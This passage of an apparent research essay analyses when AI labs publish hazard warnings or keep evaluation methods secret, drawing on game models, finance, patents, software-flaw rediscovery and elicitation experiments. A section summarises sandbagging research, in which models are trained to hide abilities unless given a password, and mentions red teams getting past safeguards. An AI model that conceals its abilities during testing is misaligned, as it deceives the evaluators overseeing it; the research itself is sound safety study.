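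Whether the subsidy is worth it depends on how much each warning helps. Let $\sigma$ be the reduction in accident risk from defenders' work and $d_1$ the increase from B's acceleration. Each warning then changes the risk by $d_1 x - \sigma$. In Ding's numerical illustration, $\sigma$ is 3 percentage points and $d_1$ is 4. If we add those figures to the example here and assume that A would lose 50 from an accident, A gains 1.5 from warning before any subsidy.

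| Benefit $b$ | Subsidy | Warnings per 1,000 hazards | Chance B accelerates | Expected accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 75 | 19% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 150 | 37.5% | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 200 | 50% | 2 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 300 | 75% | 0 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 350 | 87.5% | −1.75 |

A small subsidy helps because A ignores the harm that an accident would do to everyone else and so warns too rarely, but a large subsidy does damage. Ding finds that a subsidy can reduce the risk only when A itself would lose little enough from an accident. If A would lose 100 or more in this example, any subsidy would increase the risk. Forcing every lab to publish would be worse still, because B would see that 60% of them were advanced and would therefore always accelerate.

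Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in the model. A lab that warns pays the preparation cost, risks losing its lead, and gains only a lower chance of an accident, so it warns only if the defenders' work reduces the risk by more than B's acceleration adds. This argument fails once labs gain anything else from warning, and Ding counts publicity as such a gain. If the remark about marketing was even partly right, Anthropic's willingness to warn about Mythos isn't good evidence that the warning made anyone safer. The argument also fails if a warning protects A's own users while B's acceleration endangers other people.

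### Adding a confidential channel

Suppose A can also tell defenders privately, without B finding out. If private reporting were the only channel and reached every defender, A would report a third of all hazards at $b = 4$, B would never accelerate, and the reports would prevent 10 accidents per 1,000 hazards instead of 2.

A private channel will probably reach fewer defenders. If it reduces risk by 2 points instead of 3, A's benefit falls from 4 to 3.5. When both channels are open, an advanced lab gives up only 0.5 by reporting privately, so it will warn in public only if its expected loss from acceleration, $4x$, is no more than 0.5. If $x$ were above 12.5%, no advanced lab would warn in public, and B would stop accelerating. If $x$ were below 12.5%, too many advanced labs would warn in public, and B would accelerate more. So $x$ falls from 50% to 12.5%.

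For every 1,000 hazards, less advanced labs now send 125 public warnings, and advanced labs send 125 public warnings and 50 private reports. Together these prevent about 7 accidents, up from 2. Ding's own illustration shows a more than sixfold improvement. The private channel doesn't reduce the number of public warnings, which rises from 200 to 250.

If both channels carry the same subsidy, raising it no longer makes B accelerate more often, because the difference between the channels stays at 0.5. Publicity is harder to equalise, since a lab can't get press coverage from a private report.

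The channel also has to stay hidden from the rival, which may be difficult when the defenders are other technology companies. Google, for example, develops competing AI models and was one of Glasswing's launch partners.

### What survives weaker assumptions

Ding's appendices relax two assumptions behind the subsidy results. One is that reporting costs are spread evenly. Without it, a subsidy still raises both the rate of acceleration and reporting by both types as long as, roughly, each extra unit of benefit adds proportionally fewer new reporters the more labs are already reporting. That condition could fail if costs were very low for some labs and very high for others. The safety guarantee for unsubsidised warnings doesn't depend on how costs are distributed.

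The constant 50% belief is more fragile because it relies on B having one exact tipping point. If rivals differ in how costly acceleration is for them, a few more accelerate each time the belief rises a little. In that case, a subsidy raises the share of advanced labs among those that warn, though acceleration still dampens the rise. An official might see some change in who sends warnings, but less than they would expect from the change in the race.

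A second outcome is possible when $b$ is no more than $K_L$, as in the unsubsidised case above. If every lab expects B to treat any warning as proof of a big lead and to accelerate for certain, even a less advanced lab would lose 2 by warning and gain at most 1.5. No lab warns, so B never learns that its suspicion was wrong. Ding rules this out with a standard game theory refinement, in which B attributes an unexpected warning to the type of lab with more to gain from sending it, here the less advanced type. The refinement is reasonable, but real companies could still end up in the outcome where nobody warns.

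The appendices keep an assumption that may matter more: both types of lab benefit equally from warning, because defenders fix the same flaw whoever found it. An advanced lab might instead benefit much more, perhaps because its discoveries attract more customers. In the example, if that extra benefit exceeds 2, the difference between $K_H$ and $K_L$, advanced labs warn more often than the others, even though B accelerates every time.

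### From findings to methods

Publishing a method can reveal much less about a lab's progress than publishing a finding. A lab could explain how to make the 200 hacking programs without running its newest model on them, and a rival would learn little about how capable that model is.

A warning that describes the evaluation method can reveal more about a model's ability than the results alone. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to find software flaws. The researchers put the software in an isolated environment, gave Mythos a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability, and let it work. Separate copies examined different files, and a final copy checked the bug reports. Because the method is so simple, a reader can infer that most of the ability came from the model.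 The same results from an elaborate system of expert hints would have suggested less progress. The paper also explains that the researchers turned to undiscovered flaws because their existing benchmarks had mostly become too easy for Mythos. A lab's move to a harder test can therefore suggest that its models pass the easier ones.

A lab that wanted defenders to act without alarming its rivals could publish a hazard found with a weaker method and keep its stronger method private. Ding's model cannot represent this choice because it treats the hazard as either proven or not. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic instead withheld details of the flaws, because more than 99% were still unpatched. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some of them, which will let readers check later that Anthropic already had the evidence.

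Publishing a method also gives rivals something they can use. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) shows that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from sharing an intermediate technology that speeds up the final invention. To add this to Ding's model, suppose that copying by rivals reduces an advanced lab's payoff from publishing by 2 but doesn't reduce a less advanced lab's. At $b = 4$, advanced labs would then publish 17% of the time and the others 33%, even if B never accelerated. Only 43% of the published methods would come from advanced labs, which is too few to make B accelerate. Labs could therefore be hiding methods on a large scale without any visible race.

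Keeping a method secret may not prevent a race either, because a rival can benefit just from learning that something is possible. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model in which one firm's success helps its competitor by showing that the problem is easier than it looked. Ding doesn't include this effect but gives a possible example. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the rumours and a jump in its own model's performance led it to start work on all the open problems. Four days later its agents had solved Navier–Stokes, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

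Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with an Anthropic employee, alleged that rumours of their *method* had reached OpenAI. OpenAI denies having seen any of their work before its release. If OpenAI is right, a rumour that somebody had a result was enough to prompt a major effort, though OpenAI had no confirmed hazard to make it hesitate.

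### If the rival can't catch up

Ding assumes that B can still catch up with an advanced lab. If B can't, $v_H$ falls below $v_L$, and evidence of A's progress discourages B. Advanced labs then have an extra reason to warn, and the selection reverses.

Patent races show both effects. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win. When one firm reveals its first breakthrough, a rival with none works less hard, but a rival with one works harder. Firms reveal a breakthrough immediately only when research is difficult enough that the rival probably won't catch up soon.

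Evidence from the drug industry partly conflicts with Ding's assumption. Zhang's *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) finds that companies invest less in a disease area after a strong competitor discloses an early clinical trial there, and more after a weak one does. If AI labs behaved like this, news that a leader was ahead would slow the others down. But AI leads seem to be shorter, and a lab that can catch up quickly has little reason to give up. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) dates GPT-5.5's release to late April, about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and The Decoder reports that the two models performed about equally in the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests.

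### Data that could test the model

GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that the Mythos warning made OpenAI accelerate, because OpenAI had presumably been training it since long before the warning. Ding therefore proposes comparing a rival's actions with the schedules it had already set for computing power and releases. Defensive steps should also be considered separately, because helping defenders isn't the risky acceleration in Ding's model. For example, a week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives security workers less restricted models (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026), but it had started that programme in February.

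Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back makes the case harder to interpret. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports its chief executive as saying that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was describing what Anthropic lost by delaying a release, which it could have done without publishing any warning. Rivals may also have reacted to the delay itself. In the race model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one lab slows to the pace that would suit the whole industry, the others slow only part of the way.

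The benefit to defenders is easier to observe. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) shows 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November, 629 of them known to be patched. These fixes came from private reports to the software's maintainers, so they don't measure what the public warning added.

To test for selection, researchers would need to know about the hazards that labs didn't publish. Ding suggests that labs give confidential logs of all their evaluations to an oversight body or outside evaluator, which could compare them with the public warnings. A switch between compulsory and voluntary publication would also help, since rivals should accelerate more often after a compulsory report than after a voluntary one. But labs might run fewer tests if they had to publish the results, which would make the comparison less reliable.

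Another obstacle is the small number of warnings. Detecting a rise from 50% to 75% in the share of warnings followed by acceleration would take nearly 60 warnings before the change and as many after it, given the usual 80% chance of detecting a real rise and 5% risk of a false alarm. Zhang could use records of individual clinical trials across many companies and diseases, but only a few labs build the most capable AI models, and warnings on the scale of Mythos are rare.

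## What happens to valuable secrets in finance, industry and software security

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many evaluation methods they keep private, or how good those methods are. But researchers have measured some of the effects of publishing valuable knowledge or keeping it secret in finance, manufacturing and software security. Their figures can't settle the question for AI, but they give some idea of how much a holder loses by publishing, whether the loss is larger for better knowledge, and how long the knowledge would have stayed secret if the holder hadn't published it.

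### Stock-market predictors after publication

Finance researchers often report that some measurable feature of a company, such as a rising share price over the past few months, predicts how well its shares will do. After publication, other people can trade on the pattern, and their trades move prices and reduce the remaining profit. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured this decline for 97 predictors from 80 peer-reviewed studies. For each predictor, they simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. They compared the portfolio's returns in the original study's data, in the gap between the end of those data and publication (nearly five years on average), and after publication, up to 2013.

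McLean and Pontiff separate luck from copying by measuring returns in the gap between the end of a study's original data and its publication. Researchers try many patterns and write up the ones that look strong, some of which were partly lucky, so returns should fall as soon as the original data end, even if nobody copies the idea. Copying should mostly start with publication. The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original data. McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication. They attribute the 32-percentage-point difference to traders who learned from the published research. This is a minimum estimate of the effect of copying, because some traders read drafts early and their trades would already have lowered returns in the gap.

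Other signs point to copying. Trading volume in the relevant shares rose by about 19% after publication, and short sellers, who profit when a price falls, concentrated more on the shares with poor predicted returns. Profits fell less for patterns in shares that are costly or risky to trade. However, returns stayed near their pre-publication level for two years and fell further only in the third, although the year-by-year estimates are rough.

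Some researchers attribute more of the decline to luck. Swedroe, in *When False Factors Are Exposed*, reports later tests in which about half of the factors (another word for predictors) earned nothing or lost money on new data, even before trading costs, though he acknowledges that competition among traders may have eliminated the returns on some of them. McLean and Pontiff's estimate of the bias also grew. In their 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, the bias accounted for about 10 points of a 35-point fall and wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. In the final paper, it could account for as much as 26 points of a 58-point fall.

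Strong predictors lose more than weak ones after publication, and this matters more for adverse selection than the average loss does. In McLean and Pontiff's regression, a predictor that originally earned 1% a month loses about 0.55 percentage points, while one that earned 0.3% loses about 0.17. This closely resembles the earlier threshold example, in which publishing destroyed 60% of a method's value and holders who all got the same reward published only their weaker methods.

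But nearly all of the difference between strong and weak predictors appears before publication. By the same estimates, the 1% predictor had already lost about 0.37 points in the gap before publication, and the 0.3% predictor had lost nothing. Publication then reduced each by roughly another 0.17 points. The strongest results may have contained the most luck. If so, publication reduces a strong predictor's returns no more than a weak one's, and traders have no special reason to hide the strong ones. McLean and Pontiff suggest that traders may instead have learned about the strongest predictors early. The estimates are too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

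The sample also includes only published predictors, so McLean and Pontiff can measure how publication affects returns but cannot observe the patterns that hedge funds kept secret.

Trading profits shrink because each trader's orders move the price for everyone else, but if ten evaluators use the same prompts and tools on the same model, the tenth learns as much as the first. Wider use can still spoil test items, and a developer can patch a trick that gets past its safeguards. General know-how about elicitation keeps working, though, and a developer that shares it mainly loses a lead over rivals' products. A 58% loss is therefore probably far too high an estimate for a nonprofit with no product to protect, and for a developer it could be too high or too low.

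### One formula for trading and one for publication

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for valuing options, and Scholes won a Nobel prize in 1997. The mathematician Edward Thorp had worked out his own formula years before they published, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Edward O. Thorp, The Math Professor Who Beat Vegas, Then Wall Street*. He used it quietly to trade, and his fund returned roughly 19% a year after fees from 1969 to 1988, without a losing calendar year.

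Thorp himself thinks the Black–Scholes model was better than his. If he is right, the public got the stronger method, so this is a weaker example of valuable knowledge staying private than it may seem. Academic prizes go only to the best work, so the reward for publishing rises steeply with quality. That is the condition under which people who hold valuable methods publish their best ones. Thorp also accepts that he didn't deserve a share of the prize, mainly because he thinks scientific credit should go to people who share their ideas.

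Thorp didn't always keep his methods secret. He won money at blackjack in 1961 by counting cards and published the method in a book the next year. Casinos responded by shuffling earlier. His fund's record doesn't show how much the option formula was worth, because the fund used several strategies and Thorp was unusually careful about how much he bet. Having the formula wasn't enough to make a fund succeed, since the hedge fund Scholes went to work at in 1994 had failed badly by 1998.

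The contrast is more useful for understanding incentives than for judging which methods are better. A trader with a good formula makes money even if nobody else believes in it. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability usually has to convince someone, which is hard to do without revealing some of the method. Evaluators whose living depends on their reputation are in a position like Scholes's. A team inside a developer that finds better prompts is in a position closer to Thorp's, because it can use them to improve the product without explaining them to outsiders.

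### Secrecy in manufacturing

Manufacturers can patent an invention instead of keeping it secret, an option evaluators mostly lack. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for some years in exchange for publishing how the invention works. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) examines how much firms rely on patents, using a 1994 survey of research managers at US manufacturers. The survey sampled 3,240 laboratories and received 1,478 responses. The analysis covers 1,165 of them and leaves out very small firms. Managers estimated the percentage of their innovations over the previous three years for which patents, secrecy and other mechanisms had effectively protected the firm's advantage.

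For new products, secrecy and lead time (getting to market before rivals) each scored just over 50%, and patents came last among the main mechanisms. For new manufacturing processes, secrecy came clearly first. Rivals can buy a product and take it apart, but a process stays inside the factory. Copying a process is also harder to detect, so a patent on it is less useful. One chemical company executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" 24% of managers said the most important reason for leaving an invention unpatented was the information they would have to disclose.

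Secrecy also seems to have become more important over time. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries across two similar surveys, and secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none of them in 1983 but in 24 by 1994. They don't know why, and the two surveys used different scales, but a separate pilot survey in 1995 also found secrecy well ahead of patents. Japanese managers who answered the same questions, however, rated secrecy as the least effective of the main mechanisms.

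*Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) found much the same preference in US Census data for 2008 to 2015, from a survey sent to more than 40,000 firms a year. Firms rated trade secrets as more important than patents, and about two-thirds said that patents on inventions were not important to them at all. But the firms that patent, which make up less than 2% of companies, do over 90% of US research and development. Firms' general preference for secrecy is therefore weak evidence about what the biggest inventors do with their best ideas. Large firms also rate every kind of protection, including secrecy, more highly than smaller firms do.

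None of this shows whether firms keep their most valuable inventions secret. Cohen and colleagues warn that their scale counts innovations without regard to value. Suppose a firm has one invention worth $90 million and nine worth $1 million each. If it patents the big one and keeps the other nine secret, it will report that secrecy protects 90% of its innovations. If it patents the nine and keeps the big one secret, it will report 10%, although that one secret holds 91% of the total value. So these surveys can't test Anton and Yao's prediction that firms patent small inventions and rely on secrecy for large ones. Firms may also use both methods for a single invention. Cohen and colleagues cite work on chemical companies that patent some elements of an innovation and keep others secret.

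An evaluation method is easy to keep secret, whatever its quality, because it is much more like a process than a product. Customers see the model and perhaps a score, but not the prompts, tools and failed attempts behind the score.

The manufacturers' reliance on lead time suggests, by contrast, that some evaluation methods may not stay private. If new models make an elicitation technique obsolete within a year, its holder can use it first and lose little by publishing it later. Cohen and colleagues also found that firms protect innovations through manufacturing and sales capabilities that rivals lack. The equivalent for an evaluator is access to models. Few competitors could use a technique that requires fine-tuning an unreleased model, so its holder may lose less by publishing it than by publishing a clever prompt.

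### How long a software flaw stays secret

Security researchers can measure how long a secret lasts when its holder says nothing, which the surveys can't do. The rediscovery rate is the share of secrets that other people find independently within a given period. It matters for adverse selection because keeping a method private achieves little if somebody else will publish it next month.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied just over 200 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and these exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws for which nobody has released a fix. They estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average between its discovery and the day the flaw becomes public. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more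 than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the collection.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found much higher rates of rediscovery using a different kind of record. They examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws reported to the makers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second, independent party had also reported it, and 12.7% of the flaws were.

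| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets studied | Flaws behind a private group's exploits | Flaws reported to software makers |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider makes the flaw public | A second party reports the flaw |
| Rate within about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate within a year | 5.76% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

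Some of the gap comes from differences between the samples. The private group looked for flaws useful in an attack, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws from the people who report bugs, and use different methods. Automated testing often turns up different flaws from manual analysis. Many people search Chrome and Android, partly because Google pays for reports, so two of them are more likely to find the same flaw.

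Both estimates have problems. Ablon and Bogart had few flaws to work with, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that they measured how often secrets became public, not how often a hostile government found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues could observe a second report only until the software maker released a fix, because after that nobody has much reason to send one, so their rates are probably too low. They also had to correct errors in the first version of their paper, which gave higher rates partly because Google's automated testing system had created many of the duplicate reports. The revision also dropped an estimate that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

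### Which secrets last longest

If weaker secrets come out sooner, the remaining secrets will be better than the public ones even if nobody withholds anything because of its quality. According to figures Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, the freelance bug hunters it connects with firms rediscovered the most severe flaws less often (16.9%) than those one level down (28.1%).

Suppose 100 severe flaws and 100 lesser ones start out secret, and every rediscovered flaw becomes public. About 17 of the severe flaws and 28 of the lesser ones come out. Severe flaws then make up 38% of the public flaws and 54% of the secret ones, a form of adverse selection that occurs even if no one has a motive to hide the severe flaws.

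The same thing may not happen elsewhere. Software makers may fix severe flaws faster, which would leave less time for a second report. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant link between a flaw's features and whether it had a long or short life, though their sample may have been too small to detect one.

They did find that exploits the group had *bought* from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Perhaps the sellers had sold the same exploit to several buyers, or they preferred to sell the ones they expected to become public soon. Either explanation could also apply to contractors who sell evaluation methods to developers. A method that passes through several companies probably won't stay secret as long as one that never leaves the team that built it.

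Whether a secret gets out also depends on how its holder makes money. Someone who spies with an exploit profits only while it stays secret, but a bug hunter gets paid for reporting a flaw. An evaluator can profit both from reporting flaws and from keeping secret the technique it used to find them.

Unlike with flaws, nobody seems to have measured how often evaluators rediscover each other's methods. The rate should depend on how many people are looking and on what they do when they succeed. If $n$ groups each have a chance $p$ of finding a method in a given year, and a finder publishes it with probability $s$, the chance that it becomes public that year is

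$$1 - (1 - ps)^n,$$

assuming that the groups work independently. With $p$ at 5% and $s$ at one half, the chance is about 10% with four groups and 72% with fifty. If only one finder in ten publishes, it falls to 2% and 22%.

Anyone with an account, including academics and hobbyists who like to publish, can experiment with prompts on a released model. But only a few teams, most of them working for developers, can discover methods that require deep access to an unreleased model. Several developers could therefore know the same technique while the public does not. Its rediscovery rate would be high by Herr and colleagues' measure but low by Ablon and Bogart's.

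A low rediscovery rate can also mean that there are many equally good things to find. Ablon and Bogart note that software may contain so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one. If there are likewise many ways to bring out a model's hacking ability, one technique could stay private for years while outsiders reach the same score with another. Its secrecy would then hardly affect what the public knows about the danger.

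### When AI does the searching

All the measurements above predate AI models that can find flaws on their own. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single run of its automated system had found and written fixes for 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) notes that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws.

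Maintainers of widely used software have started to see more rediscovery. When someone reports a flaw privately, maintainers often keep it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while they prepare a fix. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within that period. A month later, Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were being reported more than once.

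These are impressions from individual projects, and another participant in the same oss-security discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), had seen little evidence of duplicates. That participant had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. This sample is too small to rule out a duplicate rate of 10%, at which a batch of twelve reports would contain no duplicates about 28% of the time.

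Under new rules, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, publicly fix flaws that people find with AI but leave out the details of how to exploit them, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности*. This policy makes sense if anyone with a similar model can find the same flaw.

Some evaluation methods could lose their secrecy in the same way. Anthropic's method for using Mythos to find flaws was simple enough that others with a comparable model could probably have come up with it. A researcher can also ask a model to suggest and test hundreds of elicitation techniques, which raises $p$ for every group that tries it. Techniques that depend on restricted access, expensive data or experience that nobody has written down should stay secret longer. If those techniques reveal the most, easier rediscovery would make more methods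 public but leave the strongest ones private.

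## Experiments on how much a stronger method reveals

Keeping an evaluation method private does little harm if the public methods lead to the same conclusion. If a private technique lets a model break into 21 instead of 20 of the 48 test programs in the hospital example, it hardly matters who has the technique. Researchers can measure such differences by testing the same model with different methods or different amounts of effort. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the gains ranged from nothing measurable to a sevenfold increase in the length of the tasks a model could complete.

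### Letting the model work for longer

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can use on each attempt, mostly to save money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular raised this limit on some of their private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. An average attempt at the highest limit cost only about $10.

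A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the gain as a time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. These are rough estimates from fitted curves, but a gap this large could easily change a judgment about risk. AISI had earlier used the lower limit to estimate how fast horizons were growing, and had warned that it might hide some ability. With the higher limit, the trend for the past year's models is about 60% steeper.

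In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds outside hacking. They ran three versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks with the same tools and prompts. The table shows the average gain over the usual limit.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain (points) |
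|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

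The two large gains are also very uncertain. The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so it amounts to fewer than one and a half extra problems solved.

The small gains on software tasks partly reflect high starting token limits. AISI's follow-up reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks, because it starts from 1 million tokens. An elicitation gap therefore means little unless the evaluator also describes the weaker method. On HealthBench, however, even a limit more than 600 times higher made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds.

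These scores also count an attempt as solved if any of up to 999 submitted answers was correct. In half of the runs, the model was told after each answer whether it was right. This feedback raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. Somebody who asks a model for expert advice and can't check the answer would benefit less than the scores suggest, but a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked.

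Newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks with large token limits, so a fixed limit may hide more of what models can do as they improve. However, a larger token limit isn't a secret technique. Anyone with enough access and money can use one, and AISI published its findings.

### Changing the software around the model

A scaffold is the program that connects a model to tools, keeps track of its work and prompts it to take the next step. Companies put a lot of effort into their own scaffolds, so one might expect those scaffolds to get much better performance from the companies' models than an outsider's general-purpose scaffold does.

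METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in their developers' coding products, Claude Code and Codex, and compared the results with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct just lets the model act, see the result and act again. Triframe has copies of the model suggest and rate several actions before it carries one out. When METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code also gained almost nothing from four times as many tokens.

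This is decent evidence that the developers' public products have no large advantage on METR's tasks. However, both products normally work with a human user, and METR's versions of them had some flaws. A moderate advantage could also have gone unnoticed. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks is more sensitive than estimating one horizon, but a range that wide could still hide substantial differences.

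*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found only small differences in success rates between scaffolds running the same model. They ranged from 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest was clearly more than chance. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. An efficient scaffold could therefore reveal much more when the token limit is tight, even if it has little advantage when the limit is generous.

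Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found larger and less consistent effects in leaderboard results for 18 models. In some cases, switching from a general scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On one benchmark, the same switch improved results for some models and worsened them for others. Specialised scaffolds may also fit their benchmarks too closely to work well elsewhere. If a scaffold's value depends this much on the model, a developer's private scaffold might work very well with that developer's models but be of little use to anyone else.

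Competitions let many teams try different methods, but the teams usually don't all use the same model. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two hacking contests that AI agents entered alongside human teams. In the first, one team had spent about 500 hours on its agent, another had spent 17, and a third used off-the-shelf Claude Code with a suitable prompt. All three solved 19 of the 20 challenges, which were probably too easy to separate them. In the harder contest, the first team's agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and the Claude Code agent solved 5. But about two-thirds of those challenges required contact with external machines, which the Claude Code setup wasn't designed for, so much of the gap may be due to a missing tool.

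For safeguards, the best test would compare how many failures different red teams find in the same model. The figures in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compare different models instead. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of a model released six months earlier. This shows that some safeguards are much stronger than others, but not how much more a better red team would find.

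### Training the model further

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model to see what it could do with more training. OpenAI did this before it released the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of gpt-oss. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can download and retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

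Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. Most of the improvement came from web browsing and from the model no longer refusing to answer, so only part of it was new ability. On professional-level hacking challenges, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. None of the other methods tried for hacking added more than four points. Overall, the retrained model still scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level.

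OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The method was much stronger than most outsiders could afford, and OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, saw the results as confirming that it was safe enough. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better scaffolds or more training data might have revealed more.

Further training seems to help most when a model has an ability but doesn't show it. Concealing an ability during a test is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team, which didn't have the password, had to work out which models were sandbagging.

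The investigators classified one of five models correctly after 160 working hours in which they could read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal activity. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would get two or three right on average.

Yet training on a single correct example of the test restored full performance in every model that was hiding an ability. The investigators still did badly because the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability. This confusion may not matter much for judging danger, because if one example is enough to bring out a dangerous ability, an evaluator should worry about it whether or not the model was concealing it.

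The experiment involved only one team of investigators and ten models, including those in a practice round. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than those a model conceals for reasons of its own.

Hofstätter and colleagues had already found in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that the best method depends on the task and on how the ability was hidden. For multiple-choice questions, better prompts were enough to bring out the ability. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked on the models that the researchers had made harder to unlock. Even an excellent prompt writer who can only send prompts to such a model could wrongly conclude that it can't code.

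*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries to recover hidden abilities by changing particular components inside the model, but still treats fine-tuning on a few correct examples as a strong baseline.

### Earlier estimates

Before most of these experiments, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on prompts, tools, scaffolds and light fine-tuning. To compare gains on different tests, they asked how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power $C$ does as well with a new technique as a model trained with $C'$ does without it, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is

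$$\frac{C'}{C}.$$

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, and having a second model choose the best of 100 answers had a gain above 26 on a mathematics test. When a technique required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though some techniques made the model up to a few hundred times more expensive to run.

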